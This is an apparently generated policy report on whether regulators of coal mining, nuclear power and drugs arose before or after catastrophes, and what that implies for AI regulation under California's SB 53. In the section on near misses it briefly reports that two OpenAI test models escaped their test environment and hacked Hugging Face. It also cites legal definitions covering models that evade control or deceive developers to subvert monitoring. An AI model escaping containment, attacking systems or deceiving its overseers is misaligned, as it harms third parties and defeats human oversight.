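# Whether regulatory agencies arose before or after catastrophe, and what that implies for AI

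## What counts as a regulator arising before or after a catastrophe?

Many people believe that governments regulate a dangerous technology only after it has hurt someone. In an October 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI*, business columnist Michael Hiltzik wrote that regulation of technology goes back at least to the late 1800s and "almost always comes well after the drawbacks and public costs" have become visible.

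Hiltzik was writing about artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for binding rules modeled on those of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, and executives like him argue that if AI regulation comes as late as regulation usually does, it could be too late to work. Hiltzik distrusts the rules that the companies propose, but he agrees that regulation normally comes late. If it always did, no government would have an agency able to prevent an AI catastrophe until after the first one, but if there are exceptions, they deserve close study. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, draws lessons for AI from the Industrial Revolution. It also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that aimed to prevent severe harms from advanced AI and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed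 in September 2024.

The claim is hard to test because Hiltzik's own examples differ in kind. A court, not an agency or statute, ended hydraulic mining for gold in California in 1884. Black lung, the disease that miners get from coal dust, is a slow harm with no single date; doctors had identified it by the mid-nineteenth century, and federal oversight of its cause began in 1969. The Securities and Exchange Commission fits the claim, since Congress created it in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. Whether the Federal Reserve came before or after the banking crisis of 1933 depends on which date one uses. It was founded in 1913, but Hiltzik holds that it had no effective oversight of banks until Congress restructured it in 1935.

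### A bureau without powers

American coal mining shows the same ambiguity over a longer period. On 6 December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 people. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American mines today, credits that explosion with moving Congress to create a federal Bureau of Mines. In the founding act, the U.S. Congress (1910) told the bureau to investigate mining methods, especially their effects on safety, and publish its findings. But Section 5 denied its staff "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines" in any state, so its engineers had no right to enter a mine, even to study why it had exploded. In October 1913 an explosion at the Stag Canon mine in Dawson, New Mexico, killed 263 people.

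Congress added powers slowly, in steps described in MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. The table pairs each main step for coal with a large disaster shortly before it, taken from MSHA's list of historic accidents.

| Year | What Congress did | Could federal officials clear a dangerous mine? | Disaster shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Founded the Bureau of Mines for research and investigation | No | Cherry, Illinois, 1909: 259 dead |
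| 1941 | Gave inspectors the right to enter coal mines | No | Bartley, West Virginia, 1940: 91 dead |
| 1947 | Set safety standards, which lapsed after a year | No | Centralia, Illinois, 1947: 111 dead |
| 1952 | Allowed withdrawal orders where danger was imminent | Yes, in larger underground mines | West Frankfort, Illinois, 1951: 119 dead |
| 1969 | Brought in surface mines and fines for every violation | Yes, with much wider powers | Farmington, West Virginia, 1968: 78 dead |

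The bureau arose after the Monongah disaster but before those at Stag Canon, Centralia and West Frankfort. It first gained the power to take miners out of a dangerous mine 42 years later, after all four disasters.

### Three dates for every case

Each case in the following chapters therefore has three dates. The founding date is the year a government set up the regulator, the power date is the year the regulator gained preventive power, and the catastrophe date is the year of the first catastrophe in its field. This scheme is original to this report, and dating regulators by their first budget or first prosecution would give somewhat different answers.

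A regulator, or regulatory agency, here means a public body with legal authority over private conduct in some field. By this definition, the Bureau of Mines was not a regulator when it was founded in 1910. This report still includes its founding date because the common claim is usually about when agencies appear, and because a research office can grow into a regulator.

Preventive power means legal authority to stop an activity before harm occurs, by licence, approval, inspection or shutdown order. Inspection counts only if inspectors can act on what they find. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, an account of the 1952 statute, explains that the 1941 law let inspectors enter mines but gave them no power to make operators follow their recommendations. This report therefore dates preventive power over coal mining to 1952. That date involves some judgement, since Congress exempted surface mines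 and mines with fewer than 15 employees, and closed those gaps only in the 1960s. The report uses the first year in which the power covered a substantial part of the field.

Requiring companies to publish plans and report incidents does not give a regulator the power to prevent harm. The nearest AI example is California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office reviews the reports but cannot refuse anyone a licence, because the law doesn't require one.

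The three dates establish the order of events but not their cause. Every step in the mining table came within about fourteen months of a major disaster, but coal mining disasters were so frequent in those decades that any law would have followed one closely. MSHA counts 305 coal mine accidents with five or more deaths between 1901 and 1925, about one a month. Some of the worst accidents also led to no new federal law for decades, including Stag Canon and the 1917 fire that killed 163 people in a copper mine at Butte, Montana.

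The dates also do not measure safety. Coal-mine disasters fell to 147 in the next quarter-century, 1926 to 1950, although federal officials still could not close a mine. MSHA attributes the long decline to research, technology and preventive programmes, and the bureau's research may have saved lives well before 1952. The figures alone cannot show how much of the decline came from that research rather than from state regulation or changes in the industry.

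Where states also regulate, the answer can depend on whether we date the state or the federal regulator. West Virginia's Department of Mines issued its twenty-eighth annual report for the year ending June 1910, so the state had evidently had some kind of mine office for more than two decades when the mine at Monongah blew up. That office didn't prevent the explosion, and the federal regulator came afterward. The American cases here use the federal regulator's date unless a state regulator changes the answer.

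### The threshold for a catastrophe

Deciding whether a regulator arose before or after a catastrophe requires a fixed definition of catastrophe. California's SB 53 provides a convenient one because it concerns AI and sets numerical thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

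The definition was still in force in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported then that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

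To apply the definition to history, this report changes it in three ways. It removes the list of AI incidents. It also removes risk, because historical records mostly cover harm that happened. Finally, it counts one product's linked harms as a single incident, because otherwise a poisonous medicine that kills people in separate households, like the drug behind the American deaths of 1937, could never qualify. A catastrophe is therefore one incident, or one product's linked harms, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

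The threshold of 50 deaths has no deep justification. An early draft of SB 53 set it at 100, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, and legislators halved it before the bill passed. The choice greatly affects how many disasters qualify. The historian Mildred Allen Beik counts 617 American coal-mining disasters between 1839 and 2001, using the government's definition of five or more deaths, and only 26 of them killed 100 or more miners.

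Applying a 2025 threshold to the nineteenth century raises other problems. The monetary threshold has to be adjusted for inflation, because $1 billion today is worth about $30 million in 1913 dollars, going by the consumer price index. This report converts older losses to today's dollars, though the dollar figure matters mostly for finance. Injuries are a bigger problem, because MSHA's list of historic disasters gives deaths but not injuries. An accident that killed 20 people and maimed 60 would meet the California threshold but look minor in that list.

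Even the number of deaths can be uncertain. The earliest disaster in Beik's period is an explosion at the Black Heath coal mine near Richmond, Virginia, in March 1839. U.S. Deadly Events, in *1839 — March 18, Black Heath Coal Mine Methane Gas Explosion*, collects seven sources, of which four give 53 dead and three give 40. According to a newspaper of the time, nobody could be sure because many of the labourers, all Black men, had gone to see their wives on distant plantations, and the superintendents did not know how many had come back before the explosion. Black Heath counts as a catastrophe if 53 people died, but not if 40 did. Either way, the Bureau of Mines arose after a catastrophe, because Monongah came before it. In a field with only one early accident, however, the choice of death count could change whether the regulator is classed as arising before or after a catastrophe.

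A fixed threshold also misses most deaths. Coal mines killed more than 2,000 people a year in the decade before 1910, so even the 362 deaths at Monongah were less than a fifth of a normal year's total. Black lung deaths would not count at all, because they don't happen in a single incident. This is acceptable here because the AI proposals concern sudden large disasters. Congress drew a similar line in 1952, when it aimed the enforcement part of the mine act at major disasters and set no fines for breaches of ordinary safety standards. But the threshold is a poor guide to which disasters lead politicians to act. Congress tightened mine-safety law in 2006, the year in which explosions killed 12 people at the Sago mine in West Virginia and 5 at the Darby mine in Kentucky. Neither explosion would count as a catastrophe under the Californian threshold.

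### Cases that resist a plain answer

Some cases stay unclear even when all three dates are known. For example, a country may set up a regulator after a disaster abroad. Its legislators acted before any harm at home, but they could point to actual deaths, which someone forecasting harm that has not yet happened cannot do. This report uses the catastrophe date from the regulator's own country and notes the foreign disaster beside it.

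Military disasters cause a similar problem. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, before any nuclear power station existed and a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombings had shown what the technology could do, but they were deliberate acts of war, and the commission's later job of keeping civilian reactors safe addressed a different danger. The commission is therefore a case of "after" only if the bombings are counted, and otherwise a case of "before".

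A near miss is an event that showed a catastrophe was possible but fell short of one. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered nothing under the Californian law. SB 53 does recognise one sort of near miss. If a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. A regulator that follows a near miss has arisen before a catastrophe but not on foresight alone, so the cases below distinguish it from regulators that arose on foresight alone.

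Founding dates mislead most often after a reorganisation, in which a government creates an agency by splitting or merging existing ones, without necessarily adding powers. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation*, the Secretary of the Interior moved mine-safety enforcement from the Bureau of Mines to a new agency in 1973, to avoid any appearance of conflict with the bureau's job of developing mineral resources. In 1977 Congress moved the work to the Department of Labor and gave the agency its present name. Congress also strengthened the law that year, so the change was more than a reorganisation. Still, dating federal mine regulation from the present agency's founding gives 1977, a quarter of a century after inspectors could first order miners out.

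The reverse error is to overlook new powers given to an existing agency. The Coal Act of 1969, passed the year after the Farmington explosion, required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine, fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones. No new agency appeared that year, so a list of agency foundings would leave out the Act.

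## Did nuclear regulation come before nuclear accidents?

Nuclear power looks like the clearest exception to the rule that regulators arrive after a disaster. The United States created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, before anyone had built a nuclear power station, and from 1954 no private company could run a reactor without the commission's licence. The accident at Three Mile Island came 25 years later. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), an essay for The National Interest, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue that the 1954 framework is a model for AI because it let the country lead in nuclear technology "safely and securely". Regulation did come first, but it is harder to credit the safety record to that early start, because for twenty years the AEC also promoted the reactors it regulated.

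### A commission for the bomb

When Congress set up the AEC, the main argument in Washington was over who should control the bomb. In October 1945 President Truman backed a bill from Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The bill stalled in the Senate because some provisions looked like backdoors for continued military influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress instead passed a rival bill that put five civilian commissioners in charge.

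The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was created to run a state enterprise. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the result as a virtual government monopoly devoted to secrecy and weapons production, with no room for private commercial use. Walker and Wellock were historians on the staff of the AEC's successor, which makes their frequent criticism of the AEC more credible. Congress conceded in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined".

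Before 1954, private reactors were not allowed, so no one had the task of protecting the public from them. The government's monopoly was in one sense the strongest preventive power it could hold, and American preventive power could fairly be dated to 1946. But the monopoly gave no one authority over the government's own reactors, which were the only ones that existed. The better date is 1954, when Congress let private companies into the field and gave the AEC authority to turn them away.

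### Licences for an industry that did not yet exist

No accident prompted the 1954 change. Britain was making progress with civilian reactors, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon do the same. The AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". President Eisenhower also wanted to show the world that a technology people feared had peaceful uses. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which became law on 30 August, ended the monopoly, made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal, and required the AEC to write regulations protecting public health from radiation.

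The AEC now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect people from it. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all three, and that its preference for the first two slowly ruined its credibility on safety. The commissioners cared about accidents because they knew a bad one could destroy the industry, but they worried more that regulation would scare companies off. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

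Licensing took two steps. A company first sent the AEC a safety analysis of its proposed reactor, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. After the company had spent the money to build the plant, it needed a second licence to load fuel and start operating. The AEC did not ask for final technical data at the first step, because the designs were new and many questions about materials and coolants were still open. Agency officials admitted that it was debatable to let construction start before they had answered every safety question.

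The first hard case came in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

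AEC chairman Lewis Strauss, trying to convince a congressional committee that industry was making progress, then let slip that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, though the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Murray disclosed the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and on 2 August it approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance said that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay a very important programme.

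Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the AEC. He ordered a study of whether to split the agency in two. His staff advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson settled for smaller reforms. He proposed to write the expert committee into law, publish its reports on licensing cases and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three, but Anderson attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted.

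### The accident on paper

That bill concerned insurance. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but a severe accident could cost far more. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without a government scheme his company would stop work on the Dresden nuclear station in Illinois. Consolidated Edison said that without one it would finish its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load fuel.

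The AEC commissioned scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to study how bad an accident could be. It published the result in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. The scientists assumed a reactor with 500 megawatts of thermal power, small by later standards. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, they placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, they estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, about $80 billion in today's money.

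The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely. A poll of experts put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew or ever would know the exact figure. When the AEC revisited the question in the mid-1960s, the estimated consequences were worse, mainly because reactors had become larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

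Few regulators have published an estimate of catastrophe like WASH-740 before their industry had properly started. Congress acted on the estimate, or at least had it available, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, but the law dealt with who would pay for the damage. The government would add $500 million of cover to the private $60 million. Senator Anderson chose the $500 million somewhat arbitrarily, to avoid giving industry a blank cheque. The total was about a twelfth of the damage in WASH-740's worst case.

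The Act led to an unusual liability system, which Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes as strict, exclusive and limited. Victims do not have to prove fault, they make their claims against a single party, and that party's liability is capped. Trout argues that nobody could have insured the industry without the cap. The cap also relieved companies of the largest losses they might cause. Walker and Wellock treat the Act as mostly a way to promote the industry, though Anderson's three reforms became law with it. The first tightening of American reactor licensing therefore followed a dispute over one permit, 22 years before Three Mile Island.

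WASH-740 also increased opposition to nuclear power, which the AEC had not intended. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the agency, called the report an "albatross around our necks", and Time magazine judged that its imaginary accident had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

### Early accidents and failed tests

Real accidents were much smaller. The table lists the main ones from Bodanski (2004) and adds whether the operator needed a licence from a regulator.

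| Year | Reactor | Purpose | Immediate deaths | Did the operator need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Windscale, Britain | Making plutonium for weapons | 0 | No |
| 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | Army test reactor | 3 | No |
| 1966 | Fermi 1, Michigan | Demonstration breeder | 0 | Yes |
| 1975 | Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | Electricity | 0 | Yes |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island 2, Pennsylvania | Electricity | 0 | Yes |

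SL-1 was a small military reactor. On 3 January 1961, its three-man crew were reassembling it when one of them pulled the central control rod out too far. The reactor exploded, killing all three. Theirs are the only US deaths that Bodanski clearly attributes to a reactor accident. Because the reactor belonged to the government, the licensing system did not cover it.

In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1, the breeder reactor on Lake Erie that the AEC had approved despite its experts' doubts. Some of the fuel melted, but very little radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt. The melting showed that a serious accident could happen in a licensed reactor near two large cities. It did not prove the experts right, since they had complained of missing information rather than predicted this failure. By this report's definition it was a near miss, and Congress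 created no new agency in response.

Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection work grew about sevenfold. Manufacturers were also selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one much larger than 200, a practice known as design by extrapolation. The AEC did informally bar reactors from city centres, including one proposed for New York, but it was more willing to allow them in suburbs.

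Engineers had long relied on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in a large reactor, molten fuel might break through the containment. Protecting the public then depended on preventing a meltdown, which meant relying on an emergency cooling system that floods the core with water if a pipe breaks, and nobody had tested one at anything like full scale.

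In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho ran crude tests of emergency core cooling. They heated a nine-inch mock core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. A power reactor's core is 144 inches long, and the test rig differed from a real plant in many other ways, so the results were weak evidence about whether a real system would fail. But nobody had predicted them, which cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to show that the systems would work.

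The AEC kept the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, partly because it was seeking support for a new breeder programme. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts. The agency then held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, starting in early 1972. The transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules.

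This was the kind of preventive regulation that people propose for AI. A regulator ran an experiment, got a bad result and restricted an industry before anyone died. But the AEC also lost much of its remaining public trust, because it had hidden the evidence and rushed its response. Courts and environmentalists had already criticized it over other matters, including its narrow reading of a new environmental law. One critic said it was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse" to have the same agency promote and regulate reactors.

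Congress finally separated nuclear regulation from promotion in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and rule-writing, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion. There had been no disaster, and safety was only one of the motives. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon had asked Congress for an agency that could speed up reactor licensing. The NRC opened in January 1975 with much the same regulatory work that AEC staff had done for two decades. The change was mostly a reorganisation, but an important one, because officials in charge of promoting reactors could no longer overrule the NRC's safety decisions. Even the NRC predates the Three Mile Island accident, and American nuclear regulation is twenty years older than the NRC.

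### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, equipment failures shut down the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the core. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

Containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, many frightened by reports that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The bubble could not have exploded because the vessel contained too little oxygen, but the NRC's experts had misjudged the danger.

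Whether Three Mile Island was a catastrophe under the Californian threshold depends on its financial cost. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which President Carter appointed two weeks after the accident, estimated that radiation would cause an average of 0.7 cancer deaths among some two million people living nearby. It reported that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. The commission put the direct financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, or roughly $4.5 billion to $9 billion today. The largest part was electricity bought from elsewhere, which is not really damage. But even at the lowest estimate, replacement power would have to make up more than three quarters of the cost to bring the rest below $1 billion in today's dollars. Three Mile Island therefore probably counts as the first American catastrophe in civilian nuclear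 power, though almost certainly not because of deaths.

The commission's report is the best evidence of how much a regulator founded early helped. The commission heavily blamed the plant's owner and suppliers. The operators were poorly trained, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The commission concluded that the problems with the training, the procedures, the control room and the handling of earlier warnings made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". But it held the NRC responsible along with the companies.

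Regulators and industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the most dramatic accident they could imagine and the one at the centre of the emergency-cooling dispute. Because such a break happens so fast that machines must respond automatically, neither group had paid enough attention to slower accidents, such as a stuck valve, in which people have time to make mistakes. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also turned off the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a strong warning 13 months before Three Mile Island, but no new instructions reached the operators.

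The NRC had also neglected emergency planning. The commission found evidence that this was partly because officials trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly because they did not want to alarm the public. Federal rules required the plant to plan for people within two miles, but during the accident the NRC considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away.

The President's Commission, led by Kemeny, found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. If a problem affected several plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license an individual plant without solving it. The President's Commission also found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the agency regulated, five years after Congress had separated it from promotion. The separation had removed the formal conflict of interest,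 but many of the same people went on doing the work in much the same way.

The commission thought the existing rules were already so voluminous that companies mistook compliance for safety, and it did not simply call for more regulation. The industry drew a related conclusion, and before the end of 1979 American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that sends experts from one company to inspect another's plants. David Victor, a policy scholar at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on INPO's advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that companies had realised that one firm's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them.

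INPO has no legal authority, so it isn't a regulator as defined here, but the utilities' mutual insurance company requires its members to join INPO. Trout, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees, recounts how INPO once forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by showing the company's board and the NRC the warnings that the utility had ignored. That tactic would have been weaker without a public regulator able to shut plants. Companies had a shared reputation to protect, but they also knew the NRC would step in if they failed, which matters for proposals to copy INPO in AI.

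### Britain and Japan

In Britain, independent regulation came after a major accident. The country opened its first nuclear power station in 1956 with no independent inspectorate, since a state body, the Atomic Energy Authority, ran its reactors. In October 1957 one of the Authority's plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire and released a large amount of radioactivity. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, and a government inspectorate began work under it.

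Britain's regulator therefore followed an accident, but perhaps not a catastrophe. Nobody died at the time. Bodanski lists an estimated 13 to 20 later cancers, well below the threshold of 50, though some later estimates run to about 100 deaths, which would put the fire above it. The fire may not have been the only cause of the law. Public electricity boards were by then building their own nuclear stations, so Britain, like the United States in 1954, was about to have reactors run by someone other than the state's atomic agency. Parliament also exempted the Authority's own sites, including Windscale, so the new inspectors could license the boards' stations but had no power over the site of the fire.

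Japan's experience suggests that founding a regulator early is not enough. It had required licences for reactors since the 1950s and had a dedicated safety agency when the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and compensation and cleanup have cost many times the billion-dollar threshold. *A cautionary note on expediting regulatory approvals of industrial projects* (Hussein, 2026) quotes the Japanese parliament's investigators, who found that both the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, and the regulators had known of the risk and had done nothing to prevent it. The investigators called this regulatory capture, meaning that the officials had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control. The safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC's regulatory staff had worked inside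 the AEC. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority.

Japan's present regulator was thus founded after the country's worst nuclear accident, but Japan already had nuclear regulation, and the accident changed who controlled it. The United States made a similar change in 1974 without a disaster, and its reformed agency still missed warnings before the Three Mile Island accident. Both countries lacked someone who would act on a known danger before it caused damage. Independence from a ministry that promotes nuclear power probably helps, but it did not solve that problem.

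### What the early start bought

American regulation came first, but foresight about accidents had little to do with it. The federal government had invented the technology for war, owned the fuel and had made private reactors illegal. When it opened the field in 1954, it could set whatever terms it liked because there was no existing industry for them to harm. Companies wanted federal involvement because they could not get enough insurance without it. The bombings of 1945 also mattered, mainly because they had put the technology in government hands.

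The best evidence that early regulation made reactors safer is what happened in later accidents. The AEC had required redundant safety equipment and had treated containment as the last line of defence, and at Three Mile Island containment held. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no containment building, and its explosion in April 1986 killed 31 operators and firefighters within about two months and spread contamination across Europe. The Kemeny Commission calculated that even if the fuel at Three Mile Island had melted through the reactor vessel, containment and the bedrock below would probably have held back most of the radioactivity, though it warned that it could not be certain.

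Other explanations fit the same record. Soviet reactors had a very different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation. American companies had their own reasons to avoid an accident that could end their business, and nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect plants. The AEC also made an accident more likely by allowing reactors far larger than any that anyone had experience operating, and by shifting money to breeder reactors from safety research on the reactors utilities were building. Early regulation seems to have done much more to make an accident less deadly than to prevent one.

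Regulating early also could not substitute for experience. After Three Mile Island the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, tightened the training and testing of operators, put at least two of its own inspectors at every plant site and began to study small failures systematically. It also required every nuclear utility to have an evacuation plan for people within ten miles. None of this needed a new agency, and most of it needed no new scientific knowledge. The AEC or the NRC could have required planning out to ten miles years earlier, but when the accident happened the federal requirement at Three Mile Island covered only two miles.

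## Did drug regulation grow only after deaths?

Nobody could legally sell nuclear power in the United States until a federal agency allowed it. But Americans had been buying medicines since colonial times, and by the time Congress considered regulating them, drug makers had customers in every town and large advertising budgets. Congress had to impose each new regulatory power on an established industry.

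Deaths did matter to the growth of drug regulation, but for three of the four laws that made the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what it is, Congress already had a bill before it when the disaster or scandal broke. People often cite the FDA as a regulator that grew in response to deaths. History News Network, for instance, explains both the 1938 and the 1962 drug laws as responses to tragedy.

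| Law | Harm | Was a bill already waiting? | Main power gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Tetanus in antitoxin and vaccine: 22 children dead | Apparently not | Licences for makers of vaccines and serums |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Adulterated food, mislabelled medicines | Yes, in many versions since 1879 | Seizure and prosecution after sale |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide: about 105 dead | Yes, since 1933 | Safety review before sale |
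| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide: thousands of children harmed, nearly all abroad | Yes, since 1961 | Proof that a drug works, and no sale without approval |

### Licences for vaccines, policing for other drugs

In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St Louis, Missouri, died of tetanus after doctors treated them for diphtheria with an antitoxin. The city's health department had made it from the blood of a horse that turned out to have tetanus, and had issued it without proper testing. That same autumn, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. In July 1902 Congress passed, with little debate, the Biologics Control Act, the first entry in the Independent Institute's list of major American drug laws, *History of Federal Regulation*. The Act required companies to hold a federal licence to sell vaccines, serums or antitoxins across state lines,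 and allowed federal inspectors to enter their factories unannounced.

Large manufacturers supported the law, which was likely to restore parents' confidence and burden smaller competitors. The law would probably not have covered the St Louis antitoxin, because the city had made it and given it away within its own borders.

Neither incident was large enough to count as a catastrophe, so the government gained preventive power over vaccines before a catastrophe, though after deaths. Congress gave the power to a laboratory of the public health service, and the FDA acquired it only in 1972. Congress accepted advance licensing for one kind of medicine in 1902 but took another 36 years to apply anything similar to the rest.

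No single disaster led to the 1906 Act. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had campaigned against food adulteration for years and had fed common preservatives to volunteers to test their effects. In 1905 *Collier's* magazine ran an exposé of patent medicines, many of which contained alcohol or opium. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, set in the Chicago meatpacking plants, came out in early 1906, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the law that June.

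Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, tested three explanations of the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906: that it served the public, that industry captured it, and that federal officials manipulated information to get it passed. They found some support for all three. Producers, consumers and officials each tried to shape the law to their own advantage.

The Act gave Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, narrow powers, which Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes as mostly concerned with finding and removing impure or misbranded goods. The bureau had no authority over a drug before it went on sale and often struggled to regulate it afterwards. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress responded in 1912 by banning claims that were both false and fraudulent, so officials had to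 prove the seller knew the claim was untrue.

Officials spent ten years and $75,000 removing claims about tuberculosis from the label of a product that had started out as horse liniment. They lost a case against Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics as a replacement for insulin. They could not stop the sale of a medicine, however poisonous, if it was honestly labelled and met its own stated standard.

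### The bill of 1933

David Cavers, a law professor at Duke University, helped draft the bill meant to fix this. His article, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, dates from five months after the law finally passed. He called himself a biased judge, but his is the closest available account of what the bill contained before anyone had heard of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture under Franklin Roosevelt, began the effort to replace the 1906 Act in the spring of 1933. He had read consumer advocates' attacks on the Act, and Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, confirmed the weaknesses they alleged. Tugwell gathered a small group of government lawyers, FDA officials and outside academics, who finished a draft in under three months. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former New York City health commissioner, introduced it on 12 June,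 though he later admitted that he had not read all of it.

The draft was strict about labels and advertising, and it let officials act against drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, but it did not require approval before sale. The drafters had been told to improve the existing system of policing, not replace it. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better, but he believed Congress would never have accepted it, and he doubted that the science was good enough to run a comprehensive system.

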